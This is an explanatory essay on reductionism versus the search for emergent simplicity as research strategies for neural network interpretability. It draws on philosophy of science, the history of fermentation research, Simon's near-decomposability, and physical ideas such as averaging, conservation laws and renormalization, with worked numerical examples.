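# Reductionism and emergent simplicity as research strategies for understanding neural networks

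## What are the two strategies, and what is there to understand in a neural network?

Reductionism and the search for emergent simplicity are two strategies for studying a system with many interacting parts, such as a gas. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A reductionist could in principle write down the position and velocity of every molecule and work out from their collisions where each goes next. A physicist looking for emergent simplicity would instead measure the pressure P, the volume V and the temperature T, which in a thin gas obey a short law, PV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant of nature. Heating the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin in a rigid container doubles its pressure, however the individual molecules are moving.

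The reductionist strategy, or decomposition, explains a system by identifying its parts, what each part does and how they interact. The other strategy looks for emergent simplicity, which is a simple regularity in the large-scale behaviour of a system whose small-scale workings are complicated. Scientists have long used both strategies, and more recently they have applied them to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers. People create such a program by running an automatic procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program does its task well, rather than by writing the program line by line. Running the procedure does not show people how the resulting program works.

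### Two ways to study a language model

Raphaël Sarfati's essay *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) compares the two strategies as approaches to interpretability, the young science of making AI models comprehensible to people. He argues that most of this research works the way a biologist maps the pathways of a cell. Researchers break a language model down into features and circuits. Features, as he uses the term, are combinations of neurons that correspond to a concept a person would recognise, such as ducks or words ending in "-ing". Circuits are networks of features that seem to carry out a piece of reasoning. He grants that this approach has helped researchers locate bugs and sources of hallucination, and that engineers can turn up a feature to make a model talk like a pirate. But he objects that it also makes things messier. To find features, researchers have to attach auxiliary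 networks to the model, and these produce millions of features that each need interpreting and could form an astronomical number of circuits.

Sarfati would like more researchers to look for patterns that hold across networks, such as scaling laws (formulas that relate a network's error to its size, its data or the computation spent on it), and for principles akin to the conservation laws of physics. His dream, as he puts it, is a second law of thermodynamics for AI systems. Readers objected, among other things, that any such law would be too coarse to detect a single harmful output. He replied that he had not meant it literally and had in mind a guiding principle, like the impossibility of perpetual motion. His early evidence consists of studies in which different networks followed similar low-dimensional paths during training, or arrived at internal representations that a linear transformation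 can map onto one another. These similarities are suggestive, but they are not yet a law that predicts how a new network will behave. He also concedes that his approach might not produce directly usable results, as the study of circuits has.

The phrase "emergent simplicities" comes from research on bacteria, and Sarfati credits it to Srividya Iyer-Biswas and Charles Wright. The review he cites, *Emergent Simplicities in the Living Histories of Individual Cells* (Wright, Joshi and colleagues, 2024), describes experiments that follow single cells through many generations under tightly controlled conditions. Cells of the same age differ in size, and the spread of sizes changes with age, but when each size is divided by the average for its age, all the distributions fall onto one curve. Between 17 and 34 °C, the cells grow and divide at very different speeds, yet the mean growth rate multiplied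 by the mean time between divisions stays the same, as if a single clock set the pace of both. Both regularities can be stated without mentioning any of the reactions in the large chemical network that produces them. Wright and colleagues present their approach as a complement to the study of mechanism. They used the regularities to arrive at a minimal model in which some molecule accumulates until it triggers division, and then to identify a particular protein as the likely candidate.

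Sarfati calls the first strategy biology and the second physics, a contrast he takes from the Princeton physicist William Bialek. However, the names of the disciplines are a poor guide to which strategy somebody is following. In *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology* (2015), Bialek described theoretical physics as a search for simple and universal mathematical descriptions and much of modern biology as an exploration of complexity and diversity, though he believed that the two could be reconciled. In *Emergence of Brains* (2025), he qualified both halves of the contrast with "at least in part" and counted the reductionist search for the building blocks of matter among the main themes of physics. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed reductionism among the features that set physics apart from biology, though an essay in Nautilus dismisses his list as thoroughly flawed.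 Biologists also do more than dissect. Naomi Saphra, who studies language models, argues in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that interpretability should follow the example of evolutionary biology.

### Three claims called reductionism

The word "reductionism" covers at least three claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes them because none follows straightforwardly from another.

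The ontological claim is that a system, such as an organism made of molecules, consists only of its parts and their interactions. Most philosophers and biologists now assume some version of this.

The epistemic claim is that what scientists know about a higher level can be derived from, or explained by, what they know about a lower one. In the classic version, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel set out in 1961, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's laws, given definitions that connect the two vocabularies. The textbook example is the gas law, PV = NkT. A molecule of mass m that bounces back and forth at speed v between two opposite walls of a cubic box of side L hits a given wall once every 2L/v seconds. It transfers momentum 2mv each time, so it exerts an average force of mv²/L. Adding up the forces from N such molecules, ignoring collisions between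 them, and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where V is the box's volume and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over all the molecules. Temperature is not a term in mechanics, so getting from this result to the gas law requires a connecting definition, kT = m⟨v²⟩.

The methodological claim is that researchers should study a system at the lowest level possible, typically by taking it apart. Some people accept that organisms are nothing but molecules and still reject this advice. William Wimsatt, for example, has argued that researchers who only take things apart develop systematic biases and overlook important features.

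For neural networks, only the methodological claim is at issue. Nobody doubts that a network consists of its numbers and the arithmetic performed on them, or that the arithmetic determines every output. The open question is where a researcher should begin, and the history of science gives no general rule. McKenzie (2025) observes in *Emergence* that physicists understood thermodynamics before they understood atoms, so they had the laws before they could derive them. In genetics, one of his examples of the opposite route, biologists found the molecular basis of heredity by breaking organisms down to cells and then to DNA. He also gives cases where knowing the parts has not been enough. A physicist who knows the position of every atom in a solid will still struggle to predict whether the material is a magnet or a superconductor, which is the kind of example behind Philip Anderson's slogan "more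 is different".

### Why emergent simplicity needs nothing mysterious

"Emergent" can suggest something over and above the parts. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent when it is merely unexpected given the lower-level rules. His example of weak emergence is the glider, a small pattern that moves across a cellular automaton, which is a grid whose cells switch on or off according to the states of their neighbours. The rules don't refer to gliders, but running them for long enough from the right starting position produces one. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and he places networks of simple artificial neurons among the weak cases. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, also recognises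 a weak and a strong form, and holds that only the weak form is compatible with physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical.

Emergent simplicity requires only weak emergence. The gas law is weakly emergent, since it can be derived from mechanics, as shown above. A regularity in trained networks that nobody has yet derived would also be weakly emergent, because whatever a network does follows from its parameters, inputs and training rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence in general as combining dependence on the parts with autonomy from them. A gas's pressure depends entirely on its molecules, yet the law holds for both helium and nitrogen, and for any of the countless ways the molecules could be moving.

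In emergent simplicity, complicated small-scale workings produce a simple regularity. Most writers on emergence have meant something close to the reverse. Chalmers, for example, works towards a definition in which complex and interesting function arises from simple mechanisms combined in simple ways. A neural network may show both patterns. It produces fluent prose from elementary operations that are little more than multiplication and addition. It also has billions of trained numbers that nobody can interpret, yet some measurements of its behavior follow a smooth curve.

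### A network with two neurons

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers. The example here has two neurons and takes one number, x, as input. The first neuron multiplies x by a number w₁ and replaces any negative result with zero, which gives h = max(0, w₁x). The second multiplies h by a number w₂, which gives the output y = w₂h. w₁ and w₂ are the network's parameters, or weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next unless training changes them. The number h is an activation, a value the network computes internally for a given input.

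Suppose the network should multiply positive numbers by 1.5. If the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the input x = 2 gives h = 2 and y = 1, while the correct answer is 3. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. It can be the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, which here is (1 − 3)² = 4.

A training step begins by using calculus to find how fast the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. For w₂ the rate is 2(y − 3)h = −8. For w₁ it is 2(y − 3)w₂x = −4. Both rates are negative, so raising either parameter slightly lowers the loss. The step then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the size of its rate. With a multiplier of 0.05, w₁ rises to 1.2 and w₂ to 0.9. The network now computes h = 2.4 and y = 2.16, and the loss has fallen from 4 to about 0.71. Training a large language model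 repeats this general kind of step an enormous number of times, with billions of parameters and with text in place of x.

If w₁ is positive, the first neuron is active only when the input is positive. "The input is positive" is therefore a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. In large networks, a feature often corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of many neurons, and seldom to a single neuron. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The two neurons form a circuit that scales positive numbers and returns zero for all others.

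The network also has a macroscopic variable, a quantity that summarises several small-scale ones as temperature does. For every positive input the output is w₁w₂x, so the product w₁w₂ is enough to predict the output. If we call the network above A, its product is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. A second network, B, with w₁ = 0.54 and w₂ = 2, has the same product and gives the same output for every input, but for x = 2 the first neuron's activation is 2.4 in A and 1.08 in B. The two networks also respond differently to further training. Another step on the same example, with the same proportion, takes A's output from 2.16 to 2.98 and B's from 2.16 to 3.66. The product alone is therefore a poor predictor of how the output will change. Predicting that also requires the difference w₁² − w₂², which training leaves unchanged if the steps are very small. Together, the product and this difference determine how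 the output will develop. The constancy of the difference is a simple example of roughly the kind of conservation law that Sarfati hopes to find on a larger scale.

A and B also illustrate universality, the appearance of the same behaviour or structure in systems that differ in detail. McKenzie distinguishes several senses of the word, including that many different systems show the same phenomenon and that many details within one system make no difference to it. He calls universality both a blessing and a curse for theory. It lets theorists leave out most of the details, but it also means that a correct large-scale prediction is weak evidence about the small scale. For example, he points out that statistical mechanics gives exactly the same relation between pressure, volume and temperature for a thin gas whether its particles are treated as classical or quantum objects.

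### Why access to every number is not enough

Anyone can read off what the two-neuron network does, but nobody can do this for a network with billions of parameters, even with complete data about it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers who have a model's parameters know each one exactly, and can compute the model's output for any input, repeat every experiment perfectly and alter any activation at any moment. A biologist in the same position would know the precise reactions in every cell of the body. Yet the researchers cannot say how the model performs a given task. The paper locates this gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and how a physical device carries out the algorithm. For neural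 networks, researchers know the third level almost completely and the other two much less well.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism, since researchers understand every individual part but not the system. That criticism seems a little too harsh. Parameters and neurons are the parts defined in the program code, and there was never much reason to expect them to explain anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the relevant variables are generally features, which researchers have to posit and then discover, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. A reductionist can agree and conclude that finding the right parts is most of the job.

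The standard for success depends on the aim, and there are at least three aims: to explain a network, to predict what it will do and to intervene on it. An explanation answers a "why" question. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks through their internal features, circuits and algorithms, the answer has to describe the steps the network takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's own activations. Matching the outputs is not enough, because an explanation that fits every output of one network might instead describe a different network that produces the same outputs through other steps.

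Prediction doesn't require any of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's pronouncement, which people can trust only for outside reasons such as a good track record. Such predictions can still have a very good track record. For example, Robert Boyle related the pressure of air to its volume in the 1660s, long before anyone could show that air consists of molecules. One goal of "learning mechanics", a programme its proponents named in 2026, is a quantitative theory of training that predicts aggregate properties of networks, much as Boyle's law does for air.

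Intervention is different again, because it can work without a full understanding of the system. In an example from McKenzie, someone who slowly pushes a piston into an insulated cylinder of gas raises the average kinetic energy of the molecules without knowing anything about any individual molecule. The engineer who turns up a feature and makes the model act like a pirate is intervening on a part, and she too may not fully understand why it works. A company deciding how large a network to train can use a reliable forecast of its average loss. But someone who has to remove one dangerous habit from a particular model needs a way to change that habit, which such a forecast does not provide.

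## When does taking a system apart explain it?

Removing one habit from a system requires that the system have parts and that the habit depend on some of them much more than on others. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, analyzed this requirement in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). His central idea is near-decomposability, which a system has when interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them.

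### Rooms and cubicles

Simon illustrates the idea with a building perfectly insulated from the outside. Walls that insulate well separate its rooms, and partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out within hours, while the differences between rooms last for days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

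The smallest version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Every cubicle exchanges heat with its room-mate at a rate of 1 per minute, so a cubicle that is one degree cooler than its room-mate begins to warm by one degree per minute. It exchanges heat with its counterpart in the other room at a rate of only 0.01. The temperature of cubicle A₁ therefore changes at the rate

dA₁/dt = (A₂ − A₁) + 0.01(B₁ − A₁),

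and the other three cubicles follow equations of the same form. Subtracting the equation for A₂ from the one for A₁ shows that a difference within a room fades at about 2 per minute, because the warm cubicle cools while the cool one warms. Averaging the two equations shows that a difference between the rooms fades at 0.02 per minute, a hundred times more slowly.

Suppose A₁ starts at 40 degrees, A₂ at 20, and both cubicles in room B at 10. After three minutes, the cubicles in room A differ by about 0.05 degrees, but the rooms' average temperatures still differ by 18.8 degrees. That difference takes about 35 minutes to halve. From the third minute on, someone with one thermometer in each room can predict the temperature everywhere, without knowing how the heat was first distributed among the cubicles.

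If both rates are 1 instead, then after one minute the cubicles in room A differ by 1.5 degrees and the room averages differ by 2.7. From this starting point, the difference inside room A never falls below half the difference between the rooms. The rooms therefore never reach a stage where each has a single temperature of its own, and a thermometer in A₁ is a poor guide to the temperature in A₂. There is also no longer any reason to group A₁ with A₂, since A₁ exchanges heat just as readily with B₁.

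The room averages still follow a simple law here, but only because the cubicles are evenly paired. If someone blocks the connection between A₂ and B₂, the flow of heat between the rooms depends on A₁ and B₁ in particular, and the averages are no longer enough to predict it. In the original building, blocking the same connection would roughly halve the rate at which the rooms even out but change little else, because A₁ soon settles close to its room's average.

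Simon makes two claims about nearly decomposable systems. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only in an aggregate way, as one room's temperature depends on the average temperature of another. The short-run claim allows a reductionist to study one part at a time. The long-run claim is equally useful to someone looking for emergent simplicity, because a room's temperature is a macroscopic variable. Chemists rely on both when they treat molecules as units. The covalent bonds within a molecule typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that can form between molecules.

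Simon concedes that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thinks the property is common in nature. Even his own examples need some adjustment. In an economy, most industries interact strongly with only a few others, but household consumption interacts strongly with nearly all of them. He also points out that nerve cells and telephone wires carry strong interactions over long distances, so researchers trying to find the parts of a brain or a telephone network have to measure what interacts with what rather than just look for things that are close together.

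### Why there might be parts to find

Simon's reason for expecting near-decomposability in nature is a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one and ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption costs him only a few parts' work. Suppose that the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added. Hora then completes a subassembly on 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of his attempts, while Tempus completes a watch on 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (He leaves out the time Hora spends on the parts he doesn't lose. Including it brings the figure down to about 2,000.)

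Simon warns against taking the number seriously as an estimate for biology. He concludes that complex forms evolve much faster when stable intermediate forms exist, so most complex systems in nature should consist of subsystems that are themselves made of subsystems.

This is a good argument that evolution built organisms out of stable pieces, but a weaker one that the pieces have stayed nearly independent. The ecologist Richard Levins, whom Wimsatt quotes, distinguished "composed" systems, such as an engineer's circuit, from "evolved" ones. An engineer can learn everything relevant about a circuit's components by studying them in isolation. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together, and it may not be clear what they are. Simon himself suggests that the world may look hierarchical partly because people fail to notice or understand the systems that aren't.

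The argument is even weaker for neural networks. The kind of training step described earlier adjusts all the parameters together rather than joining finished subassemblies. A trained network might still be nearly decomposable, but researchers would have to show this by measurement.

### How biochemists found the parts of fermentation

Even when a system has parts, they may not be obvious. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examine two heuristics for finding them. Decomposition, in their narrower sense of the word, means trying to distinguish a system's component functions and component structures. Localization means assigning a specific function to a specific structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that methodological reductionism is often described as this pair of heuristics. The study of fermentation, in which yeast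 turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, shows how both can go wrong.

*Building Interlevel Theories* (Bechtel, 1986) follows the case of fermentation in detail. In the late nineteenth century, many biologists thought that only living cells could ferment sugar. In 1897 Eduard Buchner accidentally produced fermentation in juice extracted from yeast cells. He credited the whole process to a single enzyme (a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction), which he called zymase. His result showed that fermentation doesn't need a living cell, but the process takes more than one enzyme.

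Fermentation in yeast juice slowed sharply after a few minutes, which a single enzyme could not explain. Arthur Harden and William Young found in 1906 that zymase needed a helper substance, or coenzyme, and that adding phosphate sped up fermentation for a while. The extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the added phosphate, which ended up in a compound with sugar. This compound fermented very slowly in yeast juice. Harden and Young concluded that it must be a by-product because they assumed, as was standard at the time, that any intermediate should ferment as quickly as sugar. But preparing the juice had destroyed some of the enzymes that the compound needed.

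Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb then proposed a complete chain of reactions without phosphate. Its central intermediate was methylglyoxal, which living cells could not ferment. Biochemists explained this away as an effect of adding the substance from outside, and they thought highly of the scheme for twenty years. They had used the maxim to reject a real intermediate but did not apply it to methylglyoxal, which was not one.

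The repair came from two researchers who were also thinking about what the reactions did for the organism. Gustav Embden worked on muscle, which breaks down sugar by nearly the same reactions as yeast. He had noticed that working muscle releases phosphoric acid, and in 1933 he and his colleagues proposed a chain whose intermediates carried phosphate. He had partly misread the clue, because the phosphate he noticed mostly comes from other compounds. A year earlier, Otto Meyerhof and Karl Lohmann had proposed that phosphate groups also carry energy from one reaction to another, through a molecule called ATP.

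Dorothy Needham then compared the combined scheme with measurements and found that muscle extract produced more phosphocreatine, a compound that stores energy, than the scheme allowed for. In 1937 she inferred that a second step must make ATP, and experiments with a colleague confirmed it.

By the end of the 1930s, biochemists had replaced zymase in their explanation of fermentation with a sequence of reactions and a circulating supply of phosphate. Bechtel stresses that how the reactions are organised is part of the explanation, and that nobody could have derived it from knowledge of the individual reactions. He adds in *Organization and Biological Mechanisms* that biochemists still draw fermentation as a line from glucose to alcohol, although the reactions at the side of the drawing often form cycles that link distant steps.

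Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* describes a similar progression in research on language. Many researchers thought Paul Broca had located language in one area of the brain. Carl Wernicke then divided it into several tasks in different areas, and research of this kind often goes on to find feedback between the areas.

Not everyone expects the progression to continue. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both heuristics. A follow-up paper attributes this to biological parts' dependence on context and to constraints that apply to the whole system. If what a part does changes with its surroundings, researchers would be wrong to assign it any single function.

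### When the whole is only a sum

In fermentation, the arrangement of the parts matters a great deal. For some other properties it doesn't matter at all. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, gives four conditions for a property of a whole to be a mere aggregate of the properties of its parts:

- It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or exchanges them for equivalent ones.
- Adding or removing parts changes at most its amount, and not its kind.
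- It stays the same when someone divides the system up and regroups the pieces.
- The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

In a later article, he allows that these conditions may not be fully independent of one another.

The mass of a bag of sand meets all four conditions for ordinary purposes. Volume does not always meet them, since salt water takes up less space than the salt and the water did separately. The oxygen-carrying capacity of haemoglobin fails because its four subunits cooperate, taking up and releasing oxygen more efficiently when joined than four separate units would.

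Wimsatt uses amplifiers to show how easily people can mistake a property for an aggregate. If an amplifier that doubles a signal is connected to one that multiplies it by ten, the signal grows twentyfold in either order. But real amplifiers have a maximum output. If the doubling amplifier's maximum is 5 volts, a 1-volt signal becomes 20 volts when that amplifier comes first and 5 volts when it comes last. The network with two neurons behaves similarly. While both weights are positive, swapping them never changes the output. With w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2, an input of −1 gives an output of 2, but swapping the weights gives 0, because the first neuron replaces negative values with zero.

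A property that fails Wimsatt's conditions may still be easy to explain from the parts. An electronic oscillator consists of a coil, a capacitor and a resistor connected to a voltage source. None of them oscillates by itself, but an engineer who knows their properties and how they are connected can calculate the frequency. Wimsatt calls such properties emergent because they depend on how the parts are organised, and he considers this kind of emergence compatible with reductionism.

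Whether a property counts as an aggregate also depends on the choice of parts. Cutting a resistor at random doesn't produce two smaller working components. In genetics, the frequency of a type of egg or sperm in a population is often close to the product of the frequencies of its chromosomes, but usually not to the product of the frequencies of its genes, because genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. Wimsatt recommends looking for divisions that nearly meet his conditions, since they lead to simpler theories. But he warns that researchers often find a simple sum under special circumstances and then forget those circumstances.

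### Testing whether a part belongs

Some parts of a system have nothing to do with the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. A clock would keep the same time without its paint. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for relevance called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. The hippocampus, a brain region, passes this test for navigation in rats. Damaging it makes rats worse at finding their way, and having rats navigate a maze changes hippocampal activity.

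Muscle research shows why the test has to run in both directions. In 1907 Walter Fletcher and Frederick Hopkins showed that lactic acid builds up when a muscle contracts without oxygen. Changing the behaviour therefore changed the amount of lactic acid, and until the end of the 1920s researchers generally assumed that making lactic acid powered the contraction. Einar Lundsgaard then poisoned frog muscles with iodoacetate, which stopped them from making lactic acid. As Bechtel recounts, the muscles still contracted for a time, while their phosphocreatine broke down. Since the muscles could contract without making lactic acid, making it could not be their immediate source of energy.

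Craver's test can still mislead. Stopping a rat's heart ends its navigation, and running through a maze raises its heart rate, but the heart is not part of the mechanism for navigation in any useful sense. Researchers avoid this mistake by looking for interventions with specific effects, such as one that leaves a rat able to run but not to find its way. The test can also miss a part that has a backup, since removing that part may change nothing even if the system normally relies on it. It is also hard to define an experiment on the behaviour alone, because nobody can change how a rat navigates without also changing something in its brain.

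Researchers who study neural networks already do half of this routinely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how they switch off a component, replace its activations or push them in a chosen direction, and observe the effect on the model's behaviour. For the other half, they can give the model a different task and record how the component's activations change.

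### Four conditions to check

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied the way biologists study organisms. They therefore recommend functional decomposition, localisation and systematic experiments for trained networks. Whether this will work depends on conditions that researchers can check.

Researchers first need a repeatable way to identify the parts. A list of physical components and connections, such as the wiring diagram biologists have for one small worm, may not supply the right ones, and in a neural network the candidates include both neurons and features. McKenzie suggests looking for an intermediate scale at which new entities appear and interact only weakly. Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single true decomposition, because mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A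 neuron's firing is a simple event to someone studying a brain circuit, but a complicated one to someone studying how the cell's ion channels open and close. Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it serves a researcher's purpose. That seems right, but it makes testing the parts more important. If the parts change whenever researchers change a setting in their software, they need independent evidence that each set of parts does something.

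The parts also need stable roles, or at least roles that change in a way researchers can describe. Harden and Young went wrong because a compound behaved differently in their extract than in a living cell. Researchers can check for this by observing the same part in several contexts, including unusual ones. Kästner and Crook give an example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Researchers later found neurons that responded both to images of things and to text, which explained the mistake. Somebody who had tested those neurons only on photographs without writing would have described their role too narrowly.

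Taking a system apart explains it only if the interactions between its parts are weak or tractable. To test for an interaction, researchers can change two parts separately and then together. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the parts interact. In a system of a hundred parts, a computer can test all 4,950 pairs, but not all of the more than 10³⁰ possible combinations. Strong interactions are tractable if each part has only a few and researchers can describe how they work, as biochemists could for fermentation. Feedback makes this harder. Bechtel (2011), in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, argues that a sequence of steps cannot explain a mechanism organised in cycles, because its feedback loops can generate complex behaviour over time. For such mechanisms, researchers have to calculate or simulate what the parts do together.

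Finally, a reconstruction from the proposed parts has to reproduce the behaviour of the whole, including its quantities and its response to conditions that nobody used in building the reconstruction. Needham found the missing step in the breakdown of sugar because the amounts didn't add up. The reconstruction also has to be faithful in the sense described earlier. Neuberg and Kerb's scheme led all the way from sugar to alcohol, but it was unfaithful because it went through the wrong central intermediate.

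## Why do some complicated systems obey simple laws?

Needham could check a reconstruction of sugar breakdown because it had a manageable number of steps. Most large systems are too complicated to reconstruct this way, even when scientists know the parts and the laws they follow. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, made this point against some of his fellow physicists. He accepted the "reductionist hypothesis" that the same fundamental laws control all ordinary matter, but rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone could reconstruct the universe from those laws. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity about 30 years before anyone explained it. Anderson still expected taking systems apart to remain fruitful, even where rebuilding them from their parts was all but impossible. He thought that biochemistry had transformed genetics, for example.

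It is puzzling that a law as short as PV = NkT can describe a gas when nobody can calculate what its 10²² molecules will do. Physicists have four main explanations for this kind of simplicity: averaging, conservation and symmetry, renormalization, and insensitivity to most combinations of parameters. These explanations overlap, and several can apply to the same system.

### Averaging

Each molecule in a litre of air spends about half its time in the left half of the container. With only 100 molecules, the share on the left would typically differ from one half by about 5 percentage points. With the 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a litre, it differs by about three parts in a trillion. In general, the average of N independent quantities fluctuates by σ/√N, where σ is the typical fluctuation of one of them.

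Independence matters a great deal here. If N quantities each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. Even with a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the average is at least a tenth of σ, however many quantities there are.

Molecules obey deterministic laws, at least in classical physics, so it is not obvious why they should behave like independent random draws. The philosopher Michael Strevens addresses this question in *Bigger than Chaos* (2003). When a wheel of fortune has many narrow red and black segments of equal width, the speed of the spin determines the colour, but a slightly faster spin can change red to black or black to red. Whatever the croupier's habits, about half the spins will end on red, as long as speeds that lead to neighbouring segments are about equally likely. Strevens argues that gases and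 ecosystems have a similar structure. Whether a particular fox catches a particular rabbit depends on countless details, but the rate at which foxes catch rabbits may depend only on the number of foxes and the number of rabbits. The argument requires separate encounters to be nearly independent, so it would fail for a disease that spreads from rabbit to rabbit.

### Conservation and symmetry

Averaging removes fluctuations, but it doesn't determine which quantities remain in the resulting law. Conservation and symmetry often do. Ink spreading through water is an example. In one dimension, the density ρ of ink particles follows the equation

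∂ρ/∂t = D ∂²ρ/∂x² − v ∂ρ/∂x + Rρ,

where D measures how fast the ink spreads, v is the speed at which it drifts and R is the rate at which new particles appear. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, explain why the equation needs no further terms. Particle creation matters most in the long run, then drift, then spreading, and everything else about the particles' motion fades. If particles are conserved, R is zero. If left and right are equivalent, v is zero too. Only D is left, and random motion always produces some spreading. The shape of a water molecule affects the ink's density only through its effect on D.

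A conserved quantity obeys the simplest possible law, since it stays the same, but it may reveal very little about the system. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give an example from cellular automata in *Software in the natural world*. Each cell in a ring is either on or off. At each step, a cell switches on if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on, and off otherwise. Because each cell contributes to three cells in the next step, an odd number of on cells stays odd and an even number stays even. A ring of five cells in the state 10000 becomes 11001 and then 10110. This law always holds, but in a ring of 100 cells it describes just one of the 100 bits needed to specify the state.

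Simple behaviour can also arise when a large system breaks a symmetry. Anderson begins with ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip. The laws of physics are the same for both orientations of the pyramid, and the nitrogen flips from one side to the other about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips a tenth as often. Sugar molecules, which have about 40 atoms, keep the same handedness indefinitely. A large crystal can likewise remain in one of several equivalent states for longer than the age of the universe. Its atoms hold fixed positions relative to one another, so it responds to a push as a single body. Anderson counts rigidity and sound waves among the simple behaviours that result.

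### Renormalization

Averaging explains why fluctuations are small, but not why the fluctuations of so many different things have the same shape. Physicists use renormalization to answer questions of this kind. They combine the small-scale variables into groups, rescale the result to compare it with the original, and repeat. Some features of the original description grow or persist, and others shrink towards zero.

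The easiest example is a sum of random waiting times. Suppose the probability that each wait lasts longer than t minutes is e^(−t). This is an exponential distribution, with mean and variance both equal to 1. Short waits are common and long ones are rare, so the distribution is lopsided. Its skewness, which measures this lopsidedness, is 2. Its excess kurtosis, which compares the weight of its tails with that of a bell-shaped Gaussian curve's tails, is 6. A Gaussian has zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis.

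To renormalize, add independent waiting times in pairs, subtract the mean and divide by √2. Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, describe the effect in terms of cumulants. These are quantities, such as the variance, that add up when independent variables do. Adding two variables with the same distribution doubles every cumulant, and dividing by √2 divides the cumulant of order r by 2^(r/2), so

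new κᵣ = 2^(1 − r/2) × old κᵣ.

The variance (r = 2) stays the same. Skewness (r = 3) shrinks by a factor of √2 at each step, and excess kurtosis (r = 4) by a factor of 2. The table compares waiting times with a variable that is equally likely to take any value in some interval and therefore has no skewness.

| Doublings | Terms in the sum | Skewness, exponential | Excess kurtosis, exponential | Excess kurtosis, uniform |
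|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.075 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

A single waiting time exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations 5% of the time, while a single uniform variable never does. The original distribution hardly matters for sums of 1,024 terms. A sum of waiting times exceeds its mean by more than two of its standard deviations about 2.4% of the time, and a sum of uniform variables does so about 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a Gaussian.

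It still matters for rare events. The sum of 1,024 waiting times exceeds its mean by more than five standard deviations about 9 times in 10 million, roughly three times as often as the Gaussian predicts. A law that describes typical behaviour very well can therefore be inaccurate for extremes.

The Gaussian is a fixed point of this procedure, since renormalizing it gives the same curve. Physicists call the higher cumulants "irrelevant" because they shrink as the procedure is repeated, as *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) explains. The rate at which they shrink determines how fast sums approach the Gaussian, according to *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026).

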